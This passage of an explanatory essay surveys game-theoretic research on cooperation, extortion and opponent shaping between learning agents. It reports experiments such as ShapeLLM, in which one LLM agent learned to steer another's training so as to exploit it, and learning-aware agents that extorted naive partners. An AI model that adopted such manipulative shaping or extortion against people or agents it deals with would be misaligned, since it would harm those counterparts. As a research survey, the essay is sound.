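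Many real deals also have more structure than a table of payoffs. In an auction, only the bidder knows what the item is worth to it, and in bargaining the parties make several moves in sequence. Mansour and colleagues showed that when the learner has private information, running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each thing it might know is not enough to protect it. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) identifies a stronger condition, "profile swap regret", that is necessary and sufficient for protection in two-player games of these kinds, and gives efficient algorithms that meet it. The paper also proves that calculating this regret from a record of play is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. An outsider with only the record may therefore be unable to tell whether an agent protected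 itself in this way.

A learner can also earn less because it is impossible to manipulate. Guruganesh and colleagues constructed contract settings in which the best fixed contract gets little effort from the agent and pays it little. An employer that expects to recover its money later can pay generously at first, which makes the agent far more productive. Both sides share the extra gain and end up better off than under the best fixed contract. If the agent had used a no-swap-regret algorithm, which can't be manipulated this way, the employer would have had no reason to offer more than the fixed contract, and the agent would have earned less.

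So there is no single best algorithm for a learner, but there is a strong case for no-swap-regret learning when the learner does not know what its opponent wants. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible optimiser and clearly better against some. In some games, common no-regret algorithms fail this test. A learner with some idea of its opponent's aims can do better. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) shows how to compute the best no-regret algorithm for such a learner. In effect, the learner offers the opponent a particular pattern of joint play and switches to no-swap-regret learning if the opponent departs from it.

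### Why safe moves do not make a safe policy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has two actions, any no-regret learner is safe, but only because it ends up defecting. The optimiser can then get a payoff of at most 1, and neither player gets the 3 that each would have received from mutual cooperation.

The problem is that the usual definition of regret assumes the partner would have made the same moves if the learner had acted differently, as *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) points out. Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat and cooperate in every round. Each earns 3 a round but would have earned 5 by defecting against the same cooperative moves, so each has a regret of 2 a round. In reality, the partner would have responded to the first defection by defecting too. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar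 and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that ordinary regret is the wrong measure when opponents react.

An agent that wants to cooperate has to learn a policy, a rule for responding to what has happened so far, so the two-action result doesn't apply to it. Even a memory-one policy without randomness consists of an opening move and four responses, which gives the learner 32 policies to choose from. The Stackelberg value also rises, from 1 in the one-shot game to about 4.33, the upper limit of extortion, when the optimiser can commit to a policy for the repeated game and the learner responds with its own best policy. A learner with no swap regret over whole policies would limit the optimiser to its Stackelberg value, but that value is already nearly as much as the optimiser could get through extortion.

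Some measures of regret account for the opponent's reactions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) compares the learner's payoff with what a fixed action would have earned if the opponent had been responding to that action all along. Liu and colleagues extend the comparison to policies that respond to the history of play.

No learner can keep this kind of regret low against every opponent. Suppose one possible partner always cooperates, and another cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The learner can't tell them apart without defecting. If it never defects, it earns 3 a round against the first partner when it could have had 5. A single defection against the second partner leaves it earning 1 a round from then on when it could have had 3. Either choice therefore loses about 2 a round against one of the partners. Liu and colleagues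 therefore require limits on how strongly players react to the distant past.

### Opponent shaping

Machine-learning researchers approached the same problem by trying to train agents that take their partner's learning into account, partly because ordinary learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma kept ending in mutual defection. Opponent shaping means choosing one's actions to steer how another agent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trace its history in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*.

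The best-known early method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), dates from 2018. When a LOLA agent updates its strategy, it accounts for how its behaviour will affect its opponent's next update. Two LOLA agents trained together learned to play tit-for-tat. But the method assumes that the agent knows its opponent's learning rule, relies on noisy calculations and ignores effects beyond the opponent's next update.

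M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), from 2022, removed these limits by treating a series of games, over which the opponent keeps learning, as one larger game. An inner agent plays the individual games, while an outer agent adjusts the inner one to get as much reward as possible over the series. M-FOS agents beat LOLA agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the two-level design was hard to scale.

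Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this idea to language models as ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each move was a single token, such as "C" or "D". A game lasted 20 rounds, and a trial consisted of five games in a row. The ordinary learner received a description of the game and the previous round's moves, and reinforcement learning updated it after every game to raise its payoff in a single game. The shaper also received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred during the trial. It was updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff over all five games. It could therefore learn which moves in the first game would lead its opponent to play in ways that raised the shaper's payoff in the fifth.

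The experiment covered five games. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, except that defecting against a cooperator gave 4 instead of 5. In Matching Pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 to the other if they differ. In Chicken, each player either swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if both go straight, each loses 5. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. The remaining game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave the shaper 6 instead of 3. The table gives the average payoffs per round after training.

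| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent ended up cooperating with an agent that almost always defected. This is worse for the opponent than extortion, since with these payoffs even the harshest extortioner could only approach an average payoff of 3.67. The shaper exceeded that limit by changing its behaviour as the opponent learned. It cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, cooperated for a while just enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced even that.

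The opponent suffered a net loss, since it would have earned at least 1 by always defecting. In Matching Pennies, it lost nearly every round, though it could have broken even on average by tossing a coin. A true no-regret learner would have avoided both results in the long run, but the standard training method did not provide that protection here. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained the agents for 200 to 300 epochs, and an opponent that kept learning longer might have rediscovered defection. Even so, a deployed agent could lose a great deal before it recovered.

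The shaper succeeded because it trained over a longer horizon, one that included its opponent's updates. It had no advantage in general ability, since the two players in each pair started as the same model. Its extra information did not explain the result either. When the researchers gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current game, both still earned 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, the better-informed learner averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38. But when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the opponent's moves, and with them its initial tendencies, the better-informed learner got 1 and its opponent got 3.

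The shaper also succeeded against opponents that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, earning at least 3.95 against each. The most cooperative opponent earned the least, 0.01. However, the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents but left the ordinary learner's mostly at their defaults. An attacker facing an unfamiliar agent might not have enough attempts to tune its method this well.

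The same training helped both sides in the Stag Hunt. Two ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, because hunting stag alone scores nothing. The shaper led its opponent to hunt stag every time, and both scored almost the full 4. The shaper needed no extra reward to do this, because the best outcome for it was also the best for its opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation was not the shaper's best outcome, so it led its opponent there only when it received a bonus for mutual cooperation.

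A shaper designed to benefit both players can itself be exploited. The researchers considered rewarding it with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this made cooperating its best move whatever the opponent did. The opponent's best response was then to defect, which left the shaper with 0 and the opponent with 4.

These results come from one small model that could only choose between two moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models are harder to shape or better at shaping others, and whether letting agents talk would make shaping easier. The danger is greatest for agents that keep training on their own interactions. A partner cannot steer the training of a model whose weights are fixed, although the model may still adapt to what it reads during a negotiation.

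## The case that strong self-interested agents still end up cooperating

The shaper in ShapeLLM took nearly everything from a partner that learned from only one game at a time. It might have done much worse against an equally strong partner. Optimists argue that strong agents will often have to deal with each other, or with weaker agents they will meet again, and that self-interest alone will then lead them to cooperate. They expect this cooperation to come from foresight, from the pressure two agents put on each other when both try to manipulate, and from selection, which removes strategies that do badly against their own kind.

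### Foresight

A far-sighted agent compares what it gains by defecting now with what it loses later. Against a partner that never forgives a defection, a strategy known as Grim, cooperating pays if δ is at least 1/2, as shown earlier. The threshold comes from three of the standard payoffs:

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the gain from one successful defection, and the denominator is the gap between the payoff from that defection and the payoff under the punishment that follows. An agent that looks only at the current round will defect whatever δ is, so the ability to look ahead favours cooperation.

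But punishment deters an agent only if it leaves the agent worse off than cooperating would. The 1 in the denominator is what the agent earns once its partner stops cooperating. If a strong agent could then earn 2 a round with someone else, the threshold would rise to 2/3. If it could earn 3, the threshold would be 1, which can't be met if the game has any chance of ending. Concern for future earnings would then give the strong agent no reason to treat this partner well.

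Foresight also does not ensure that cooperation is fair. Under the full folk theorem, as stated in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026), sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that some sequence of moves can produce and that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself. The equilibria are "subgame perfect", meaning that carrying out a punishment is also in the punisher's interest when the time comes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1, so such players can sustain an average of 3 each, but they can also sustain 3.73 for the extortioner and 1.91 for its partner.

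### Partners with unequal resources

The two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have the same moves and the same stakes. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied repeated cooperation between players who don't. In each round of their game, every player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divides the pot equally among the players. With two players and a productivity of 1.6, contributing 1 returns 0.8 to each, so the contributor loses 0.2 and its partner gains 0.8.

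They proved that if any strategy can sustain full contributions, Grim can. For two players, this requires that for each player i, with partner j,

δ × rⱼeⱼ/2 ≥ (1 − rᵢ/2) × eᵢ,

where e is a player's endowment and r its productivity. The right side is what player i saves in a round by contributing nothing. The left side is what j's contribution in the next round is worth to i, multiplied by the chance that there is a next round. The table applies this condition to the five cases that Hauser and colleagues later tested on people.

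| Case | Endowments | Productivities | Payoff to each if both give everything | Lowest δ that sustains this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 80 | 0.37 |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 87.5 | 0.23 |
| Richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 72.5 | None |

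In the second row, full cooperation gives the richer player only 5 more than the 75 it could have kept, while the poorer player gains 55, so the richer player is the one tempted to stop contributing. If it held more than 80% of the total endowment, no continuation probability would keep it contributing. In the last row, full cooperation would leave the richer player worse off, with 72.5 instead of 75.

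Inequality can also help cooperation when the richer player is the more productive one. Cooperation then needs a lower δ than under full equality and produces more. A productive player gets back most of what it contributes, so it gains little by withholding its contribution, and a large endowment gives it more to withdraw if its partner defects. For productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player holds about 69% of the total endowment.

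People behaved roughly as the theory predicts. In the online experiment of Hauser and colleagues, pairs earned most when the richer player was more productive, and cooperation quickly broke down when the richer player was less productive. Wang and colleagues repeated the five cases in a laboratory in Beijing, and pairs again earned most when the richer player was more productive. They earned least when the richer player was less productive, but even in that case, where the theory predicts no cooperation, they contributed about 55% of their endowments, compared with about 70% under full equality.

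The benefit of inequality disappeared when Wang and colleagues changed how the pot paid out. In a second set of games, each player received a fixed reward if the contributions reached a threshold and nothing otherwise, as in efforts to stay below a climate tipping point. Pairs with unequal endowments reached the threshold less often, even when the richer player was more productive. Players could divide the burden in many ways, and a rich player may think equal amounts are fair while a poor one prefers equal proportions.

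The rules of these games divide the pot equally. A stronger AI agent that could negotiate the division might demand a larger share before contributing anything, and the games leave out this danger. The 2019 result shows when unequal partners can keep contributing if the rules already protect the weaker partner's share.

### Mutual pressure

Agents that learn by trial and error may never find cooperation, even when it is an equilibrium. The pairs of ordinary learners in the ShapeLLM experiment, for example, did not find it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of how stronger learners escape mutual defection, and that explanation begins with extortion.

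They paired naive learners, which consider one game at a time, with learning-aware agents. Like the shaper, these agents train to maximise their total payoff over a long series of games. Against naive learners, the learning-aware agents developed strategies much like Press and Dyson's extortion, even when they started out always defecting.

Two agents that had learned to extort became cooperative when they then trained against each other. An extortioner profits because its partner keeps cooperating while receiving the smaller share. Another extortioner won't keep cooperating on those terms, because it responds to defection by cooperating less. But it also rewards additional cooperation, so each agent's payoff rises when it cooperates more. Unlike in Press and Dyson's simulations, where only the victim adjusted, both agents adjust here, and each pushes the other towards cooperation.

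Learning-aware agents that trained only with their own kind from the start never got out of mutual defection. They had no naive learners to observe, so nothing in their experience showed them that their moves could change a partner's strategy. In mixed groups, naive partners gave them a reason to stop defecting, and learning-aware partners gave them a reason to stop extorting each other. They ended up cooperating with one another while still extorting the weaker, naive learners.

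More foresight of this kind does not always help. Meulemans and colleagues also studied LOLA, an early shaping method in which an agent predicts its partner's next learning updates. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead. When they looked many updates ahead, each treated the other as a learner it could shape and tried to extort it, and both did badly. When a new naive learner then trained against one of these far-sighted agents, the far-sighted agent extorted it.

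How much the weaker agent loses depends on what its result is compared with. In a richer game, two agents collected apples, which grew faster when one of them spent time cleaning a nearby river. Each agent could also briefly freeze the other. The learning-aware agents got naive ones to do an unfair share of the cleaning. The naive agents still earned more than they did with partners trained by older shaping methods, who were less skilful at manipulating them, because the agents fought less and there were more apples.

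#### Adapting within a single game

This account needs some agents that update quickly and others that observe them and update more slowly. Deployed language models mostly have fixed weights, but they adapt to what they read during a conversation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this adaptation can take the place of the naive learner.

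The agents were small neural networks that chose each move based on all the previous rounds of a 100-round game. In each round, both players got 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other got −1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms.

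When Weis and colleagues then removed the fixed strategies from this set-up, the learning agents fell into mutual defection. The learning agents also fell into mutual defection when the researchers kept the fixed strategies but told each agent at the start either the five probabilities of its opponent's fixed strategy or that it faced another learner. An agent with this information does not need to work out its opponent's behaviour as it plays.

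To see why that need matters, the researchers reproduced the process one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to adapt, identifying each opponent's behaviour during the game and settling on the best response to it.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. Because the frozen agent reliably moved towards whatever paid best, the new agent could lead it into cooperating on bad terms.
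3. They trained two of these extorting agents against each other. Within a game, each drew the other into cooperating more. Those games paid better, so training reinforced the cooperative moves, and over many games both agents became cooperative.

In the full experiment, all of this happens at once. The agents must adapt to do well against the fixed strategies, adapting makes them vulnerable to extortion, and their attempts to extort each other turn into cooperation.

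The second step is the most relevant to weaker agents. With one of the two algorithms, the new agent averaged about 1.25 a round against the frozen one. With these payoffs, the frozen agent could have received at most 0.5, half of what it would have received from mutual cooperation. It could adapt within a game but couldn't change its weights, so it couldn't learn to resist. A cheap model that a small business deploys and never retrains would be in much the same position. The experiment is therefore better evidence that peers who can extort each other will cooperate than that the weaker of two unequal agents will be safe.

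Even between peers, cooperation may be fragile. With the algorithm that produced the harshest extortion, some pairs in the third step began to cooperate but later returned to mutual defection. The fixed length of 100 rounds did not affect such small networks, but a more capable agent could count the rounds and reason backwards from the last one. AI agents in a real market may well know which company's model they are dealing with, which would bring them closer to the version of the experiment in which agents knew their opponents and defected.

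Agents that are alike may have another way to cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes idealised agents that predict their own future actions as well as the world around them. Such an agent can reason about others that run similar algorithms, and so can cooperate in ways that standard agents cannot. But the more two agents differ in ability, the less one can learn about the other by predicting itself.

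### Selection

Suppose users drop agents that earn little and developers copy those that earn a lot. Replicator dynamics is a simple model of this process, in which types that earn more than average become more common. Successful extortioners multiply until they meet one another, and then each earns only 1.

The table shows long-run payoffs for the extortioner from earlier, which gains three times as much as its partner. The generous strategy in the last row instead makes its own shortfall one and a half times its partner's whenever the players' payoffs fall short of 3.

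| Strategy | Earns with its own kind | Earns against the extortioner | Extortioner earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous | 3 | 1.29 | 1.86 |

Among unconditional cooperators, extortioners spread until they make up four ninths of the population. At that point both types earn about 2.5 points a round, less than the cooperators earned before the extortioners appeared. Against tit-for-tat or the generous strategy, the extortioners' share of the population shrinks whatever the mixture, although generous players earn less than extortioners in every direct match.

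*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) gives a similar example, with a zero-determinant strategy that holds its partner's payoff at 2. Its opponent was Pavlov, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. The coercive strategy averaged 27/11 (about 2.45) against Pavlov, while Pavlov averaged 2. But Pavlov earns 3 against itself, and the coercive strategy earns only 2 against itself because it holds every partner to that payoff. Pavlov drove it to extinction from every starting mixture tested.

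Extortion can help cooperation get started. In the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, populations of only constant defectors and Pavlov players could stay stuck in defection for a long time. Extortioners do as well among defectors as the defectors do, so they can multiply there by chance. Once defectors are rare, Pavlov players replace the extortioners.

Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies last. In their simulations, populations of 100 that began with extortionate strategies and evolved among zero-determinant strategies moved to generous ones. When any memory-one strategy could appear, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most durable generous strategies as expected by chance. In a large population, a generous zero-determinant strategy resists replacement by any other strategy if its shortfall is less than about twice its partner's, at least when payoffs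 affect survival only weakly. More lenient strategies give away too much to resist replacement.

#### What selection leaves unprotected

A strategy that does well in a population may not protect an individual agent. Against a constant defector, the generous strategy in the table averages 0.86, less than the 1 it would have earned by defecting too, while the defector averages 1.57. The generous strategy does well overall because most of its partners cooperate, but that doesn't help an agent whose main trading partner defects. Pavlov does even worse. With the standard payoffs, it averages only 0.5 against a constant defector, while the defector averages 3, as much as Pavlov earns with its own kind. Pavlov can therefore let in constant defectors, even though it eliminates coercion.

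Extortioners that choose their victims also survive selection. Adami and Hintze considered coercive agents that recognise one another by a tag and cooperate among themselves. Among constant defectors, these agents take over if they start as more than 20% of the population. If their opponents also recognise and cooperate with their own kind, the required share rises to 69%. Adami and Hintze expected the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents could learn to copy the tag.

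A large tournament suggests that selective extortion earns high scores even without tags. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament of 204 strategies and measures how closely each one's play resembled extortion against each opponent. Three pure extortion strategies won more than 85% of their matches but finished 200th, 201st and 202nd, averaging about 1.8 points a round. The two best strategies won fewer than a quarter of their matches but averaged 2.94. They cooperated with other high scorers and behaved extortionately towards many of the weaker strategies. When the population was allowed to evolve, they ended with the largest shares of it, while selection worked against strategies that extorted indiscriminately. Both had been produced by automated training for high scores, much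 as developers might train a commercial agent.

The argument from selection also assumes that extortioners eventually meet each other, but buyers' agents mostly meet sellers' agents, and a platform's agents mostly meet those of its users. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two separate populations, using the example of host animals and the microbes that live inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts later evolved extortion and kept more than 90% of the surplus on average. The slower side won because it held to its demands while the faster side adjusted to them. A company that seldom changes its purchasing agents could gain the same advantage over suppliers that constantly retrain their agents to win its business.

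## The case that a weaker agent can protect itself

A weaker agent could do well by holding to its demands, as the hosts did in the simulation with microbes, if it knew what to demand. It would not have to outthink its partner, because a developer could write the strategy in advance and a very simple program could follow it. On this view, a weaker agent's safety depends more on having a good rule for when to cooperate and when to refuse than on matching its partner's ability.

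A no-swap-regret learner has one such rule, which protects it but leads to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it then earns only 1 a round. To earn more, an agent needs a strategy that earns 3 a round with a willing partner and can't be exploited by an unwilling one.

### Friendly rivals

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) defines a friendly rival as a strategy that is both *efficient* and *defensible*. A strategy is efficient if, when both players use it, the probability that they both cooperate approaches 1 as the chance of a mistake (such as defecting when they meant to cooperate) approaches zero. It is defensible if no partner can earn a higher long-run average payoff than its user, whatever the partner does and however much it remembers.

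With the standard payoffs, defensibility rules out all three kinds of harm in the long run. The user never earns less than its partner, so it has no relative shortfall and gets at least half of the joint gain. The two payoffs always add up to at least 2, so the user averages at least 1 and has no net loss. Always defecting gives the same protection but is not efficient.

Mistakes make the two properties hard to combine. In a game without mistakes, tit-for-tat is a friendly rival. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until the next mistake, which may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long game they average 2.25 each instead of 3, however rare the mistakes are. A more forgiving strategy would avoid this, but a partner could then defect on purpose and pass it off as an accident.

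Murase and Baek's solution is to make whoever defected repay the other player, whatever the reason for the defection. Their strategy, CAPRI, looks at the last three rounds and follows five rules that give it its name:

1. Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake, by cooperating while the partner retaliates.
3. Punish a partner that breaks mutual cooperation by defecting once, and then cooperate again if the partner accepted the punishment.
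4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

The table shows what happens when both players use CAPRI and the partner makes a mistake.

| Round | Agent | Partner | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Defects (punishes) | Cooperates (accepts) | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |

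Each player gets a total of 5 from rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6, so both lose the same amount from the mistake. If the partner defected on purpose and keeps defecting, the agent defects as well, and the partner gets 5 once and then 1 a round. The partner can restart cooperation only by cooperating alone for a round, which gives the agent 5 in turn.

Few strategies are friendly rivals, meaning both efficient and defensible. Murase and Baek counted them among strategies that don't use randomness and found none that remember only one round. Of the 65,536 strategies that remember two rounds, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only eight are both. About 7 trillion of the strategies that remember three rounds are friendly rivals, but that is only one in 2.6 million. An agent would be unlikely to find one by chance, but it can copy one that is already known.

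If both players use a friendly rival, neither can gain by switching to another strategy. A player that switches can't earn more than the other, because the other's strategy is defensible, and the two can't earn more than 6 a round between them. The player that switched therefore earns at most 3, which it was earning already. This holds however intelligent that player is, and even if it knows the other's strategy in full. A weaker agent can therefore announce that it uses CAPRI, and has a reason to, because its partner then knows how to earn 3. A friendly rival also doesn't depend on the exact payoffs, whereas an extortioner must know them to calculate its probabilities.

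However, a strong agent can also use CAPRI, and the strategy does not protect weak agents from each other or from strong ones. Suppose CAPRI defects by mistake against an agent that always cooperates. The cooperator does not punish it, so the history fits none of the first four rules, and CAPRI keeps defecting. CAPRI earns 5 a round and the cooperator earns 0 until a rare combination of further mistakes occurs. Murase and Baek required their strategies to outscore unconditional cooperators because otherwise such cooperators could multiply in a population by chance and let defectors in.

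Protection is harder in groups. In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, Murase and Baek (2020) consider n players who each decide whether to put a token into a common pot. When one player withholds its token, an onlooker can't easily tell whether it is punishing someone else's mistake or taking advantage of the group. A friendly rival for n players must remember at least n rounds to tell these apart. Murase and Baek's version remembers 2n − 1 rounds, or five for three players. It counts how often each player has defected since everyone last cooperated, and players who have defected less often than someone else keep defecting until the counts are equal. If one of three players defects by mistake, the other two defect in the next round while the first cooperates, and then all three cooperate again. But once everyone is defecting, cooperation can restart only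 after all but one player cooperate by mistake in the same round, which could take extremely long in a large group.

### What extra memory is worth

A friendly rival remembers only a few rounds, while a strong partner may remember all of them. Press and Dyson showed that a longer memory gives no advantage against a player that looks only at the last round. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) extends the reasoning to players with any fixed memory length. Suppose an agent looks back two rounds and its partner looks back a thousand. We could record how often the partner cooperates after each of the 16 possible two-round histories. A second partner that looked back only two rounds and cooperated at those same rates would give the agent the same long-run payoff. So an agent that is safe against every partner with its own length of memory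 is also safe against partners with longer memories.

Each agent would need a different replacement partner, so a long memory can still help a player with several opponents. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) found that optimised strategies with longer memories can outperform memory-one strategies in that setting.

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, measured a strategy's complexity by the number of internal states a machine needs to carry it out, rather than by memory. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for each move. Ben-Porath studied zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the player with the larger machine has a strong incentive to exploit its opponent.

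In Matching Pennies, a player loses if the other can predict its choice. A machine with n states can repeat a list of n moves chosen beforehand by coin toss. To predict the moves, its opponent must first record the list, and there are 2ⁿ possible lists. Ben-Porath proved that if the larger machine's size is only a polynomial in n, such as n³, its advantage disappears as n grows. An exponentially larger opponent can work out which list it is facing and win from then on.

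This defence is weaker than a count of states suggests. A device with 100 bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰ different states, so recording 100 coin tosses takes only about 100 bits, which any AI agent that keeps a transcript can manage. The weaker agent would do better to toss a new coin in every round, so that the stronger agent can't predict its moves. But even perfect unpredictability secures only what a player can guarantee itself without the other's help. That is 0 in Matching Pennies and 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so this defence prevents a net loss but doesn't protect the weaker agent's share of the gains from cooperation.

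### Making extortion unprofitable

An extortioner that will not change its strategy gains nothing over mutual defection when it plays a friendly rival. Its strategy requires its gain to be three times its partner's, but the friendly rival's defensibility prevents it from gaining more than its partner. Both conditions hold only if neither side gains anything, so both average the mutual-defection payoff of 1 a round. The friendly rival forgoes the extra 0.91 a round it could have had by giving in.

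*Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) explores a less drastic form of resistance. Chen and Fu call a fixed strategy "unbending" if an extortioner earns less against it by demanding a more unfair split. The extortioner then does best by lowering its extortion factor χ to 1, which means an equal split.

The generous strategy from the discussion of selection does not adapt to its partner. Its payoff always falls short of 3 by one and a half times as much as its partner's does. This restricts the two payoffs to a straight line, and the extortioner's strategy restricts them to another, so the payoffs must lie where the lines cross. As χ rises, that point moves down the generous player's line, and both players earn less.

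| χ | Extortioner against unbending agent | Unbending agent | Extortioner against full cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.29 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 1.15 | 3.94 |

This reverses Press and Dyson's ultimatum. The partner's strategy is now the fixed one, so an extortioner that cares about its own payoff has to moderate its demand. Even a simple program can be unbending, so ability doesn't decide which of them gives way. Chen and Fu found that when both sides adapt, the unbending player can still bring about fair cooperation if it keeps some of its resistance while it learns.

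An unbending strategy may not be safe. The generous strategy earns less than an extortionate partner until that partner backs down, and it suffers a net loss against a partner that always defects. It suits an agent whose partner is greedy but responsive. An agent that knows nothing about its partner does better to play a friendly rival strategy.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

An agent that flatly refuses unfair bargains gives up much of what it could gain from cooperation, especially when the other side honestly disagrees about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up with less than a fair bargain would have given it.

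In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they can get 12 each by cooperating and 8 each by defecting. The first agent thinks 12 each is fair. The second thinks it should get 13 and the first agent 11. If the first agent accepted that split, others would have a reason to claim that they deserved more too. But it can safely agree to get 10 while the second gets 11, because the second then gets less than 12 and gains nothing by asking for more. The second agent can also accept, since the first gets less than 11. Together they lose 3 points, but each does better than the 8 it would get if both defected.

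One commenter suggested that each agent get what the other considers fair for it, here 11 and 12, which wastes only 1 point. But each agent's claim would then affect only the other's payoff, so a spiteful agent could reduce its partner's share without reducing its own.

Yudkowsky later achieved the same effect by randomizing the response. Suppose one agent proposes how to split 10, the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. If the responder thinks 5 is fair and is offered 3, it accepts with a probability just under 5/7. The proposer keeps 7 if the responder accepts, so on average it earns slightly less than 7 × 5/7 = 5, the amount it would have earned by making a fair offer.

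| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | just under 5/6 | just under 5 | about 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | just under 5/7 | just under 5 | about 2.14 |
| 1 | 9 | just under 5/9 | just under 5 | about 0.56 |

The responder should go a little further below these limits as offers get worse, so that the proposer loses more with each step away from fairness. A responder that rejected every offer below 5 would also deter unfairness, but it would get nothing from a proposer that was stubborn or mistaken, or that had a different idea of fairness.

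The same calculation works for a whole relationship. Suppose an agent knows that its partner will always play the extortion strategy with χ = 3. Giving in would earn the partner 3.73 a round and the agent 1.91, while refusing would earn each 1. If the agent gives in to just under 73% of such partners and refuses the rest, an extortioner expects slightly less than the 3 it could earn by playing fair, and the agent averages about 1.67.

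To set the right probability, the responder has to know what the proposer would get if its offer were rejected. Suppose the proposer offers 3 out of 10 and could get 3 elsewhere if the responder refused. Accepting with probability 5/7 would then give the proposer about 5.86 on average, more than the 5 it would get from an even split. If 5 still counts as fair, the responder must accept less than half the time to make the unfair offer unprofitable, which reduces its own expected payoff from 2.14 to below 1.5. If the proposer could get 5 elsewhere, even certain rejection would leave it no worse off than making a fair offer.

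The responder also needs a standard of fairness, which the proposal does not supply. Yudkowsky assumed a method for finding the fair division. A responder that sets its standard too low will accept poor terms every time, and one that sets it too high will lose deals that would have benefited it.

### What people do when a computer extorts them

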